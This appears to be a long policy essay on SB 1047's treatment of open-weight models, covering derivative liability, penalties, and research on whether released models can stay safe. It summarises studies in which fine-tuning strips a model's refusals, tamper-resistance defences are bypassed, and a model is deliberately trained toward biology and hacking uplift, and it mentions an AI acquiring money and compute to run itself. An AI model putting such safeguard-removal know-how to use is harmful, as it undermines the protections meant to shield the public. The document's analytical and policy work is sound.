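In the $40 million case, the original developer still had to consider in its safety protocol whether others could use the model to create another covered model in a way that might enable a critical harm. The example of the five strangers shows a gap in the August rule. Together they used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a new covered model, but none of them did enough alone to count as its developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from deliberately splitting up a run. That would not have helped if the five didn't know about each other, as is often true of people who build on open-weight models.

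### Copies the developer did not control

The shutdown and incident-reporting duties applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The enrolled text put the same limit on the duty to secure derivatives against theft and tampering, and on the clauses covering staff compliance and yearly statements.

The clauses on release had no such limit. Developers had to have safeguards "to prevent the covered model and covered model derivatives from causing" a critical harm, and the ban on releasing a model when the risk was unreasonable also mentioned derivatives. Neither clause specified who controlled the derivatives. Developers also had to take care that people could trace the actions of derivatives back to those derivatives.

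In these clauses, "covered model derivatives" probably included derivatives made by other people, though a developer's lawyer might have argued that the term meant only the developer's own throughout. The drafters wrote that limit into many neighbouring clauses but left it out of these. The testing rules also support the broader reading. A developer had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which were defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and other people are the ones most likely to remove safeguards. If their copies did not count, the rules on derivatives would have had very little effect on open-weight models, which are the easiest for outsiders to modify.

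The lawyer would have had a better argument about timing, because the developer had to take care before release but did not have to track every copy afterwards. If someone later found a cheap way to make the model dangerous, that alone would not have shown the developer had been careless. The developer would have had to consider the discovery in its yearly review, and probably to stop offering the weights if the risk had become unreasonable, but it would not have had to recover copies already in circulation.

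Developers would have had the demanding duty of predicting, before release, what strangers would do with cheap fine-tuning, but they would not have been answerable for everything those strangers did. Calvin wrote that the original developer was not liable if a bad actor who made a safe model dangerous could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. Few people can build a $100 million model from scratch, so this defence would seldom have worked in that form. It would have been stronger where an equally capable open-weight model was already available, so the first company to release a given level of capability would have taken the greatest legal risk.

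### A mistake in the final definition

The enrolled text also contains what looks like a drafting error. Its definition of a derivative includes a copy that someone has fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25" operations, but only if the cost "exceeds ten million dollars". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated this condition in its summary of the bill. Read literally, the definition would have made the original developer responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tuned for $15 million, as a derivative, but not for one fine-tuned for $30,000, the reverse of what Mowshowitz and others understood the rule to be.

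The drafters probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a new covered model, where it belongs, without noticing that it had the opposite effect here. A court could have avoided the problem in several ways. A cheaply fine-tuned copy still gets its abilities from more than 10^26 FLOP of training, so it might count as a covered model itself. A copy "combined with other software" was a derivative regardless of cost, and almost everyone who uses a model combines it with other software. A court would probably have chosen one of these readings, but a company facing a large claim would certainly have argued for the literal one.

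### Penalties

The April text of SB 1047 allowed a court to order a developer to delete a model and its weights. It also based civil penalties on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, rather than on training compute alone. The August amendments removed deletion and full shutdown from the named remedies, although a court could still have ordered any relief it considered appropriate. They also limited these civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat. Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to impose serious fines only after a potential catastrophe, and called the change a big compromise.

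The final bill tied the penalty to the cost of training the covered model, even if the harm came from somebody else's $30,000 fine-tune. For a billion-dollar model, the cap would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. For the smallest covered models, the first-violation cap of $10 million was 2 percent of the $500 million in damage that counted as a critical harm. Damages would have been a greater risk to developers, because the Attorney General could also seek them, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them.

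The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction before any harm occurred. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before it continued commercial distribution. Such an order works well for a company that serves a model, but for an open-weight model it would have had to come before publication, when the Attorney General might not have known enough to ask for it. The developer had to publish its safety protocol before training, but its first compliance statement, including the outcome of its risk assessment, was not due until 30 days after release. Unless an employee warned the state earlier, the Attorney General might have learned of a serious risk only after thousands of people had the weights.

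### What the bill added to negligence law

Californians already have a general duty not to injure others through carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) cited the Civil Code provision that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Supporters relied heavily on this duty. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care and that the bill merely clarified the standard. Mowshowitz wrote that a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would be sued under existing law and would probably lose.

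SB 1047 would have changed open-weight developers' liability as well as clarifying it. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer could argue that a stranger's deliberate crime was the real cause of the injury, or that it could not have foreseen what the stranger would do to the model. Courts sometimes accept such arguments. The bill would have made them much harder to win because it expressly required developers to test for modifications and to take care over derivatives, so a company could hardly have called a modification unforeseeable.

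The bill would also have produced evidence in the form of a written protocol, test records and yearly audits. Under negligence law, once the damage is done, victims generally have to reconstruct what the company knew. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of companies making similarly powerful models. The comparison might have counted against an open-weight developer if the other companies kept their weights private and could monitor their users.

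SB 1047 would have added duties to existing law without replacing any of it. A developer that complied with the bill could still have faced an ordinary lawsuit, and a small fine-tuner with no duties under the bill could still have faced a negligence claim or criminal charges. The veto left that general law in place. People harmed by a fine-tuned copy can still sue the company that released the original model, but they have to persuade a court that the company should have foreseen what a stranger did with the model.

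## Whether a released model can be made to stay safe

Whether a company should have prevented others from misusing its model depends partly on whether it could have. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly privacy committee doubted that a developer could keep a model safe after other people had heavily fine-tuned it, and the evidence at the time supported them. Later research is more mixed. Developers still cannot make a model's refusals persist through fine-tuning, but they can leave out some kinds of dangerous knowledge thoroughly enough that restoring it takes real effort.

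### What researchers knew in 2024

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has learned from a large part of the internet, and that knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper that described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further fine-tuning can remove this wrapper. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for modified models, cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to suppress refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them, so a business that adapts a model to its own records might damage the safeguards by accident.

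In August 2024, as SB 1047 approached its final votes, Tamirisa and colleagues published a method for building safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. During training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model, and the developer then adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse harmful requests afterwards. The first results were promising, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams later found that the method struggled against fine-tuning attacks and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. One of those teams published in December 2024, after the veto. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) then got past both this method and a newer one without any fine-tuning. Their attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

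A company that relied on this method to release a model in August 2024 could have cited a published paper in support. Four months later, the safeguard would have been in doubt, and the company could not have recalled the weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

To test a safeguard applied before training, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, trained several models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

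Their filter began with a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen", drawn from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. A simple program flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, and about 8 percent of the documents did. The stricter version of the filter removed everything the program flagged. In the more lenient version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. This check took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

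To measure the result without handling truly dangerous material, the researchers used an existing multiple-choice test on related subjects, such as how viruses change as they spread. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

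The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best available post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

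The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors that might cost a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more, but they expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text than computing power. The biology collection and test questions used in the study cost other researchers over $200,000 to make and covered only the safer neighbouring subjects. An attacker would need more dangerous text and the expertise to recognise it.

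The attack used 0.06 percent as much computing as the original model's training. For the smallest model SB 1047 would have covered, that share of training would cost about $55,000. The bill would have left that model's developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to 30 percent as much computing as the original training, more than 500 times the attack's share. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with those in ten earlier papers and found none longer, so the evidence in 2025 covered only the low end of that range. Their models were also small. By the standard formula, training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/4,400 of the bill's threshold.

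### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. The models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented this, but none of the researchers' defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

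They reply that a person whose model can find a dangerous paper with a search tool could find it without the model. This is a good answer when the person needs a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is fitting many papers together and working out why an experiment failed. A model might help a great deal with that work without having memorised anything.

Filtering also does little to change how a model behaves, as opposed to what it knows. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that the models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime does not depend on any particular document. They also added false biology to the training text, expecting this to strengthen the effect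 of filtering, but it often improved the models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI, which released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out how dangerous it would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. SB 1047 would have moved responsibility to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner spent more than $10 million, so this attacker was close to the most capable one the original developer would have had to prepare for.

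The researchers easily removed the model's refusals with a round of training that rewarded it for complying. It then refused almost nothing and was as capable as before. Next, they trained it to use a web browser for biology questions and gave it specialist biology data. They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High". In biology, a "High" rating means a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a browsing version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

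Training it to hack achieved much less. After training on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, the model did only slightly better on harder ones, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily and gave up too early. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field.

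Wallace and colleagues did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more dangerous. They also used fairly basic software to run the model. Their results are therefore a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, though a higher minimum than testing the unaltered model would have given.

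OpenAI's decision also depended on what other companies had already released. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models, which could probably have scored higher if they had, so gpt-oss probably added less risk than the comparison suggests. But the researchers warned against relying on this comparison alone. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single company appearing to have added much risk.

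### Why filtering worked in one case and not the other

OpenAI had also cut the text in several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. They removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way as gpt-oss's, and the two models did equally well on biology, so halving the text had no visible effect.

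This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them will probably still learn the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, and also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare these and other results and conclude that filtering can work for a whole scientific field but not for a narrow topic or a general attitude. Larger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses. A developer might not discover this until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. The paper's 22 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization sponsored SB 1047, and a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.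 They agree that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

Checking that knowledge has been removed from a model does not show how hard it would be to restore. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The researchers trained the model to stop recognising one category of news article, then retrained it to recognise the category again. One version recovered in 280 steps, while another, which differed in a scaling factor, recovered in 25 under the same attack. This was a single run on a small model, and the knowledge was removed after training rather than filtered out beforehand. Still, the result is a reason to test a model's resistance by attacking it directly instead of inferring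 it from the knowledge the model appears to lack.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because a programmer who can find and fix a security flaw knows much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues list this problem among the open questions. The Chinese company Moonshot provided the first large example in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights.

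Moonshot had released the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, in July, and British and American government testers examined it that month in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, but that it failed to take control of the target program in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average.

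K3's successor was much better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the ability grew along with general training, partly from security text in the coding data and partly from security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the security text and exercises from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the ordinary programming material. It also trained a comparison version with the security material left in.

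Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The scores are in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
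| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. There are two likely reasons. First, Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal could not affect anything K3 had already learned. Second, many of the skills a model needs to exploit flaws, such as reading unfamiliar code and persisting through a long task, also make it good at programming. gpt-oss lacked those skills a year earlier, when specialised training barely improved its hacking.

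The scores compare the two versions as Moonshot released them, and do not show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. That would probably take less effort than restoring filtered biology knowledge, because security researchers publish many accounts of how they exploited old flaws and a computer can check immediately whether an attack has worked. A model with web access could also look up some of what it had not learned.

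AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights help defenders check old software. The removal worked by that standard, since the unfiltered version would have scored above DeepSeek's and the filtered one scored below it. But a model that can exploit four out of five recent flaws is dangerous in absolute terms, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

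### What reasonable care could have meant in 2024

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have asked what a careful company knew and could have done at the time. In 2024 such a company could not have relied much on refusals, since published work had already shown how cheaply other people could remove them. Depending on a tamper-resistance method that was only a few weeks old would have been rash. A court would probably not have expected a company to rely on filtering either, since nobody had yet tested it as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues later did.

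The company could, however, have tested its own model by attacking it. Researchers already knew how to remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it on a dangerous subject, and the bill's testing rules mentioned such modifications. If the altered model was no more use to an attacker than a search engine, the company would have had a good legal defence for releasing the weights. But if it gave serious help with a biological weapon, no known technique would have made the weights safe to release, and reasonable care would have meant keeping them private.

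Whether an open-weight developer could meet the duty to have safeguards therefore depended almost entirely on what its model could do without them. The limited duty exemption had depended on much the same thing. The developer of a harmless model could have met the duty, but the critics were right that the developer of a very capable model might have had no way to meet it and still release the model.

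### What it could mean now

A company making the same decision today has more options, so a court could reasonably expect more of it. OpenAI's model card states that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". *TamperBench* notes that developers still often test only the original version. A company that tested only the original before releasing a very capable model in 2026 would have difficulty calling its tests careful, especially since the bill would have let a court compare them with its competitors' tests. An attack costing a few million dollars is expensive for a small laboratory, but it is a few percent of the $100 million minimum training cost of a covered model.

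Filtering training data is harder to treat as a standard, even though it uses little computing and, for biology, has better evidence behind it than any safeguard added later. That evidence comes from small models that had never been trained as chatbots, and the filter may remove material that biologists need. Developers also have to decide on filtering before training, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability afterward cannot undo the model's training on the relevant text. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training began, which was the right time to decide, but in 2024 few developers would have known what to write about filtering.

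A careful test would also need to give the model documents and a search tool, because people now use models that way and because every defence in *Deep Ignorance* failed once the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it still controls access. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. That allowed up to twelve days to see how people used the model, which is a short time but more than Moonshot would have had if it had published the weights on the first day.

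No safeguard yet protects against hacking nearly as well as filtering appears to protect against biological misuse. A developer's best argument is the one OpenAI and Moonshot both made, that attackers could get nearly the same help elsewhere. SB 1047 would have given this argument some weight when a rival's model was as capable. But every company could make the same argument, and the standard of care would then depend on the most capable model anyone had released, which is the danger Wallace and colleagues described.

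Even a very thorough test can only use the methods available at the time. In 2025 gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it wasted time and handled its tools badly, and Wallace and colleagues noted that better supporting software might have helped. Anyone who still has the weights can add such software once someone writes it.

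## Supporters who weighed the value of open release and backed the bill

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot fully predict how others will use them. Some supporters of SB 1047 concluded that developers should keep the most dangerous models private, but did not want the law to stop the release of harmless ones. They publicly explained how they thought the bill would burden open-weight developers and why they still wanted it to pass.

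Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted *Thoughts on SB 1047* on 30 May 2024, six days before Wiener's first June amendments. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, co-founded Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing creative work. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Yoshua Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source. Mowshowitz valued open weights much less than the others but proposed changes that protected the people who release them.

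### Which models the bill would have kept private

Greenblatt argued that the bill in effect prohibited open release only for models with hazardous capabilities. The bill still included the limited duty exemption when he wrote, and he expected companies behind the leaders to claim it before training. Only the companies training the most capable models yet, perhaps three of them, would have to train and test a model before claiming the exemption, and they too could publish the weights if they found no hazardous capability.

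If the tests found a dangerous capability, the developer could not publish the model "until the world gets sufficiently robust" for that level of capability to be harmless. A model that finds flaws in old software, for instance, becomes less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws. Greenblatt was describing something closer to a delay than a permanent ban, though the delay might be very long for a model that could help make biological weapons. He thought this was a reasonable trade because nobody can reverse a release, but not a clear-cut one, since the benefits of release might sometimes be worth the spread of dangerous abilities.

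Leo Gao took a similar view of the final text in *My takes on SB 1047* (2024). He had read the whole bill before signing a letter supporting it, and had checked the basic legal terms with a law professor one of the sponsors recommended. He thought developers should keep a model private if it could cause a critical harm without its safeguards, if someone could remove those safeguards for less than $10 million using known attacks, and if the benefits of releasing it unprotected did not outweigh the harm. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the decision would usually have depended on what the model could do and how much good its release would bring.

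Mowshowitz wrote in the spring of 2024 that open weights "are unsafe and nothing can fix this". He acknowledged that the bill might therefore cap open-weight models' capabilities at some unknown level above GPT-4 while closed models kept improving, and he counted this among the bill's real downsides. He added that closed models might be capped too, because people could reliably get around their refusals with carefully written prompts. He thought critics who said the bill would kill open source mostly meant that open-weight developers could not meet any safety requirement and wanted to be exempted.

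His claim about open weights was largely right for the highly capable models he was describing, given the tools available in 2024, but it is too broad for open models in general. He himself expected the bill to cover very few of them, and a model too weak to help cause a disaster is safe to release however people modify it. The later experiments on filtering biology out of training data also suggest that developers can do something about the problem, at least in that field.

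In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the critic Dean Ball called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and wished its supporters were more candid about where it was heading. He thought many of them saw open-source AI as close to an existential threat. That is fairly close to Mowshowitz's view, but not to Greenblatt's. Ball's complaint about candor does not fit Greenblatt, Gao or Mowshowitz, who all wrote plainly that the bill would eventually keep some models from being released.

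### Changes to protect harmless models

Greenblatt guessed that the bill would apply too early, and he tentatively suggested raising its bar for hazardous capabilities. He thought prohibiting open models would probably be a mistake under a variety of world views if they did not pose a substantial risk. He believed regulation should mostly be concerned with AI takeover or disasters that kill more than 100 million people, and should begin somewhat earlier only as a precaution. He drafted a replacement for the bill's definition of hazardous capabilities, which he called "premature and half baked". Under his draft, a model would count as hazardous if there was more than a 10 percent chance that it met any one of his conditions.

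| Danger | SB 1047 | Greenblatt's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Fewer than 20 moderately competent people could kill over a million in one incident |
| Hacking | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure | Skilled attackers become more than twice as effective |
| Acting alone | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage from conduct that would be a serious crime | The model could earn over $1 billion and obtain computers to run itself, if nobody tried to stop it |
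| AI research | Not listed | Researchers become more than twice as fast |
| Elections | Not listed | Swinging US elections costs a fifth as much per vote |

Greenblatt meant to raise the threshold for counting a model as hazardous, and for weapons he clearly did. But his draft would have been stricter in other ways. It would have covered a model that doubled the speed of AI research even if that model never helped anyone attack a power grid, while SB 1047 would not have. He was also unsure how much the higher threshold mattered. A model that could cause $500 million in damage might soon be followed by one that could double a competent country's ability to launch cyberattacks, and in that case a low threshold would do little harm.

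He put more weight on the definition of a derivative, and his support depended on legislators fixing it. He proposed that a modified model stop counting as a derivative once someone had spent more than 25 percent of the original compute or cost on it. Developers would have had to account only for modifications within that limit, using methods invented in the following two years. If politics required a smaller figure, he would accept 2 percent of the original compute and only the methods already known. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the 2 percent limit would have meant considering attacks costing about $2 million at 2024 prices, compared with about $30 million under the rule the Legislature eventually adopted. A two-year limit would have particularly helped open-weight developers, who have to anticipate new methods before they publish the weights, whereas a company that serves a model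 can respond to them as they appear.

Legislators never added a time limit. But within a week of Greenblatt's post, Wiener introduced a 25 percent rule for derivatives. He also followed Greenblatt's suggestion to delete the clause covering models that merely performed as well as a 10^26 FLOP model. Mowshowitz had already proposed limiting derivatives to 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower, so that the original developer of a very large model would not be responsible for a fine-tuning run that was itself large enough to produce a covered model.

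Mowshowitz wanted this change partly to close the loophole for companies that trained someone else's model much further. He doubted that a court would have held the original developer responsible for the result, but he wanted the wording fixed so that nobody had to rely on a court to interpret it sensibly.

Mowshowitz also proposed changing how the bill measured a model's contribution to a disaster. Under the spring text, the test was whether the disaster would have been much harder to cause without any covered model. He thought the comparison should be with a world where people still had covered models known to be safe. If a criminal group used an open-weight model to run its payroll and schedule its meetings, the model would make the group more productive, but so would any safe model of similar quality. He did not think the developer should be blamed because the criminals happened to choose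 its model.

The final text dealt with much of this problem by requiring that a model "materially" enable the harm. But its exclusion for public information still applied only to information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than covered models. Under that exclusion, a developer could have pointed to smaller models already in circulation, but not to a rival's covered model, even if anyone could download it. To cite the rival's model, the developer would have had to argue under the general test that its own model had not materially contributed to the harm.

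Readers of Gao's post disagreed about how much this exclusion would protect developers. One argued that it would not protect a developer whose model explained published biology unusually well, because an ordinary person could not have understood the original papers, though a teacher who made equally clear videos would face no such liability. Another replied that the bill's test was what an ordinary person could access, not what they already knew, and that models too small for the bill to cover already made nearly all published information accessible. If that reply is right, each release of a capable small model would reduce the liability of developers of larger ones.

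### Lessig's case that the bill would help open models

Lessig (2024) went further than the others and argued that the bill would benefit open-source AI. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, published in The Nation on 30 August, he answered members of Congress who had written to Wiener opposing the bill. They feared that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer could switch it off at any time.

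Lessig replied that the members of Congress had misread the shutdown clause, which he compared to a rule requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids. He also asked whether they would want a developer to leave a model running while it caused mass casualties. He argued that a company that builds on an unreasonably dangerous model can itself be sued for the harm, so a way to stop that harm "could make the underlying product more valuable".

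But a circuit breaker reduces the entrepreneur's risk only if it works on the entrepreneur's copy, and Lessig himself pointed out that the shutdown clause covered only copies the developer controlled. Someone running a downloaded model can already turn it off. The clause would therefore have done very little for people who build on open-weight models, although it would not have hurt them either.

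The bill's other provisions support his conclusion better. A company choosing between two open-weight models could have read both developers' safety protocols and risk assessments and picked the more carefully tested one. If something went wrong, that choice would have helped show that the company had been careful. The effect on most businesses would probably have been small, because they worry much more about wrong answers and leaked customer data than about disasters costing $500 million.

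Lessig's argument about licences is stronger. Open-source developers have long used licences to disclaim liability for economic losses, and he thought this often made sense for ordinary software. But a software licence does not override tort law, which covers injuries people cause one another. He saw no good reason to excuse developers from taking reasonable care when the danger was mass casualties, a notable concession from a founder of Creative Commons.

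He was less careful when he wrote that nothing in the bill would restrict access to open models. This was true of the open-weight models available in August 2024, since none was large enough to be covered, but the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a future covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. Greenblatt, who also supported the bill, described this effect more accurately.

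### What followed from the fact that release is permanent

Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, supported the bill mainly as a measured first step that would turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal ones. The article, which Wiener's office helped to arrange, appeared in Fortune on 15 August as a reply to Li. Bengio answered critics who feared the bill would harm open source by pointing out that release is permanent, and wrote that he did not see open source as "an end in itself that is always good no matter the circumstances". He gave the example of an open-source model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms prohibited this, but the developer could not take back a model it had already released.

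SB 1047 would not have applied to that case, which did not involve one of the bill's critical harms. But the case shows that a licence can do little once people have the weights, and Bengio used it to argue that the public had to act before much more capable models were released. He told open-weight developers that complying with the bill would take real work for future models, and that terms of service prohibiting illegal activity would not be enough.

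Bengio and Mowshowitz both believed that nobody could recall a dangerous model after release, but they disagreed about the limit on the shutdown duty. Bengio welcomed it, explaining that its drafters had designed it so that open-source developers could comply. He was satisfied because developers still had to take care before release. Mowshowitz regretted the limit because he wanted a fallback if that care failed.

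Greenblatt thought a developer who was unsure was justified in waiting because release is permanent. A company that keeps its weights private for a year loses a year of benefits but can still publish later, whereas it cannot undo publishing too early. The argument is persuasive when the possible harm is very large. It is weaker if the benefits of release are also hard to recover, for example if independent safety researchers spend that year without a capable model to study, or if a few companies use the year to secure their control of the market. None of these supporters tried to measure those losses, although the people most worried about open models usually considered them.

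Bengio also thought the balance between the risks and benefits of release "should be decided through a democratic process" rather than by the most reckless company. SB 1047 would have only partly achieved this. The Legislature set the standard of unreasonable risk, but each developer would have applied it first, and a court might not have reviewed the developer's decision until the weights were public.

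### How soon the danger would arrive

The supporters differed somewhat on when they expected dangerous models, which affected how much they thought the bill would restrict open release in the near future. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* on 7 August. They warned that catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades", and predicted that the need for the bill would become even more evident within a year, when companies released their next models. They did not discuss open weights.

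Greenblatt expected a longer gap between the compute threshold and real danger. He thought the first models above 10^26 FLOP, such as GPT-5, would probably lack hazardous capabilities, which might appear only well beyond the threshold. He cared so much about the exemption because, without one, the bill would place its full duties on a generation of models that he thought developers could safely release. Gao similarly wrote that the bill would not affect open-source models in the near term because they would not be powerful enough to contribute to a critical harm.

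Later evidence has been mixed. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 supported the slower estimate. Just over a year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores suggested that "years" was the better guess for hacking, though exploiting flaws in a test is not the same as causing a critical harm.

People who expected the danger to come later could still support a law now. Mowshowitz argued that if a disaster came first, legislators would write a much harsher law, since "a crisis does not typically make good law". He called SB 1047 the best light-touch bill anyone was ever going to get. People who value open weights have particular reason to consider this argument, because if someone used a downloaded model to kill thousands of people, legislators might well ban the release of many harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

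### Whether to trust regulators and courts

Greenblatt's support depended on assumptions about enforcement as well as about AI. He had spent only about four hours on the post, but he ended it with an appendix on the beliefs he would have to give up before he stopped endorsing the bill:

- A developer whose model was unlikely to have hazardous capabilities, and who tested it reasonably well, could claim the exemption without trouble. He said he would oppose the bill if he thought the state could successfully challenge exemptions for models as plainly safe as GPT-4.
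- AI posed a substantial risk of catastrophe unless people took precautions that might be costly. He had in mind future systems that could cheaply do intellectual work that only human professionals could do at the time.
- At least one of several further dangers was real. AI systems might develop aims their makers did not intend, or favour attackers over defenders. They might cause the world economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year, with risks of its own. Or a lack of regulation might weaken Western democracies relative to their adversaries.
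- The bill would not make the AI industries of those democracies much less competitive, except where there was a reasonable case for costly safeguards.

The Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption less than three weeks later. In a comment on 23 July, Greenblatt wrote that this made him less certain the bill was good, though he still expected it to do more good than harm. He noted that companies trailing the leaders could no longer claim an exemption before training, which would raise their costs substantially. Many open-weight developers were among those trailing companies.

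In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024), Mowshowitz blamed the bill's opponents for the removal of the exemption. He thought their campaign had got a provision removed that only narrowed the bill, and that they presumably hadn't realised this. The committee had its own reasons for removing the exemption, but the Chamber of Commerce had certainly attacked it, and open-weight developers lost their clearest protection.

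Greenblatt worried that courts or officials might apply the bill far more strictly than its drafters intended, or that developers might claim exemptions after careless tests. He also pointed out that a company could claim an exemption because its model was weaker than another company's exempt model. If the state then successfully challenged the other company's claim, it was unclear what would happen to the weaker model. A company serving that model could have suspended it until this was resolved, but if the company had published the weights, suspending its own service would have done little to stop others from using the model.

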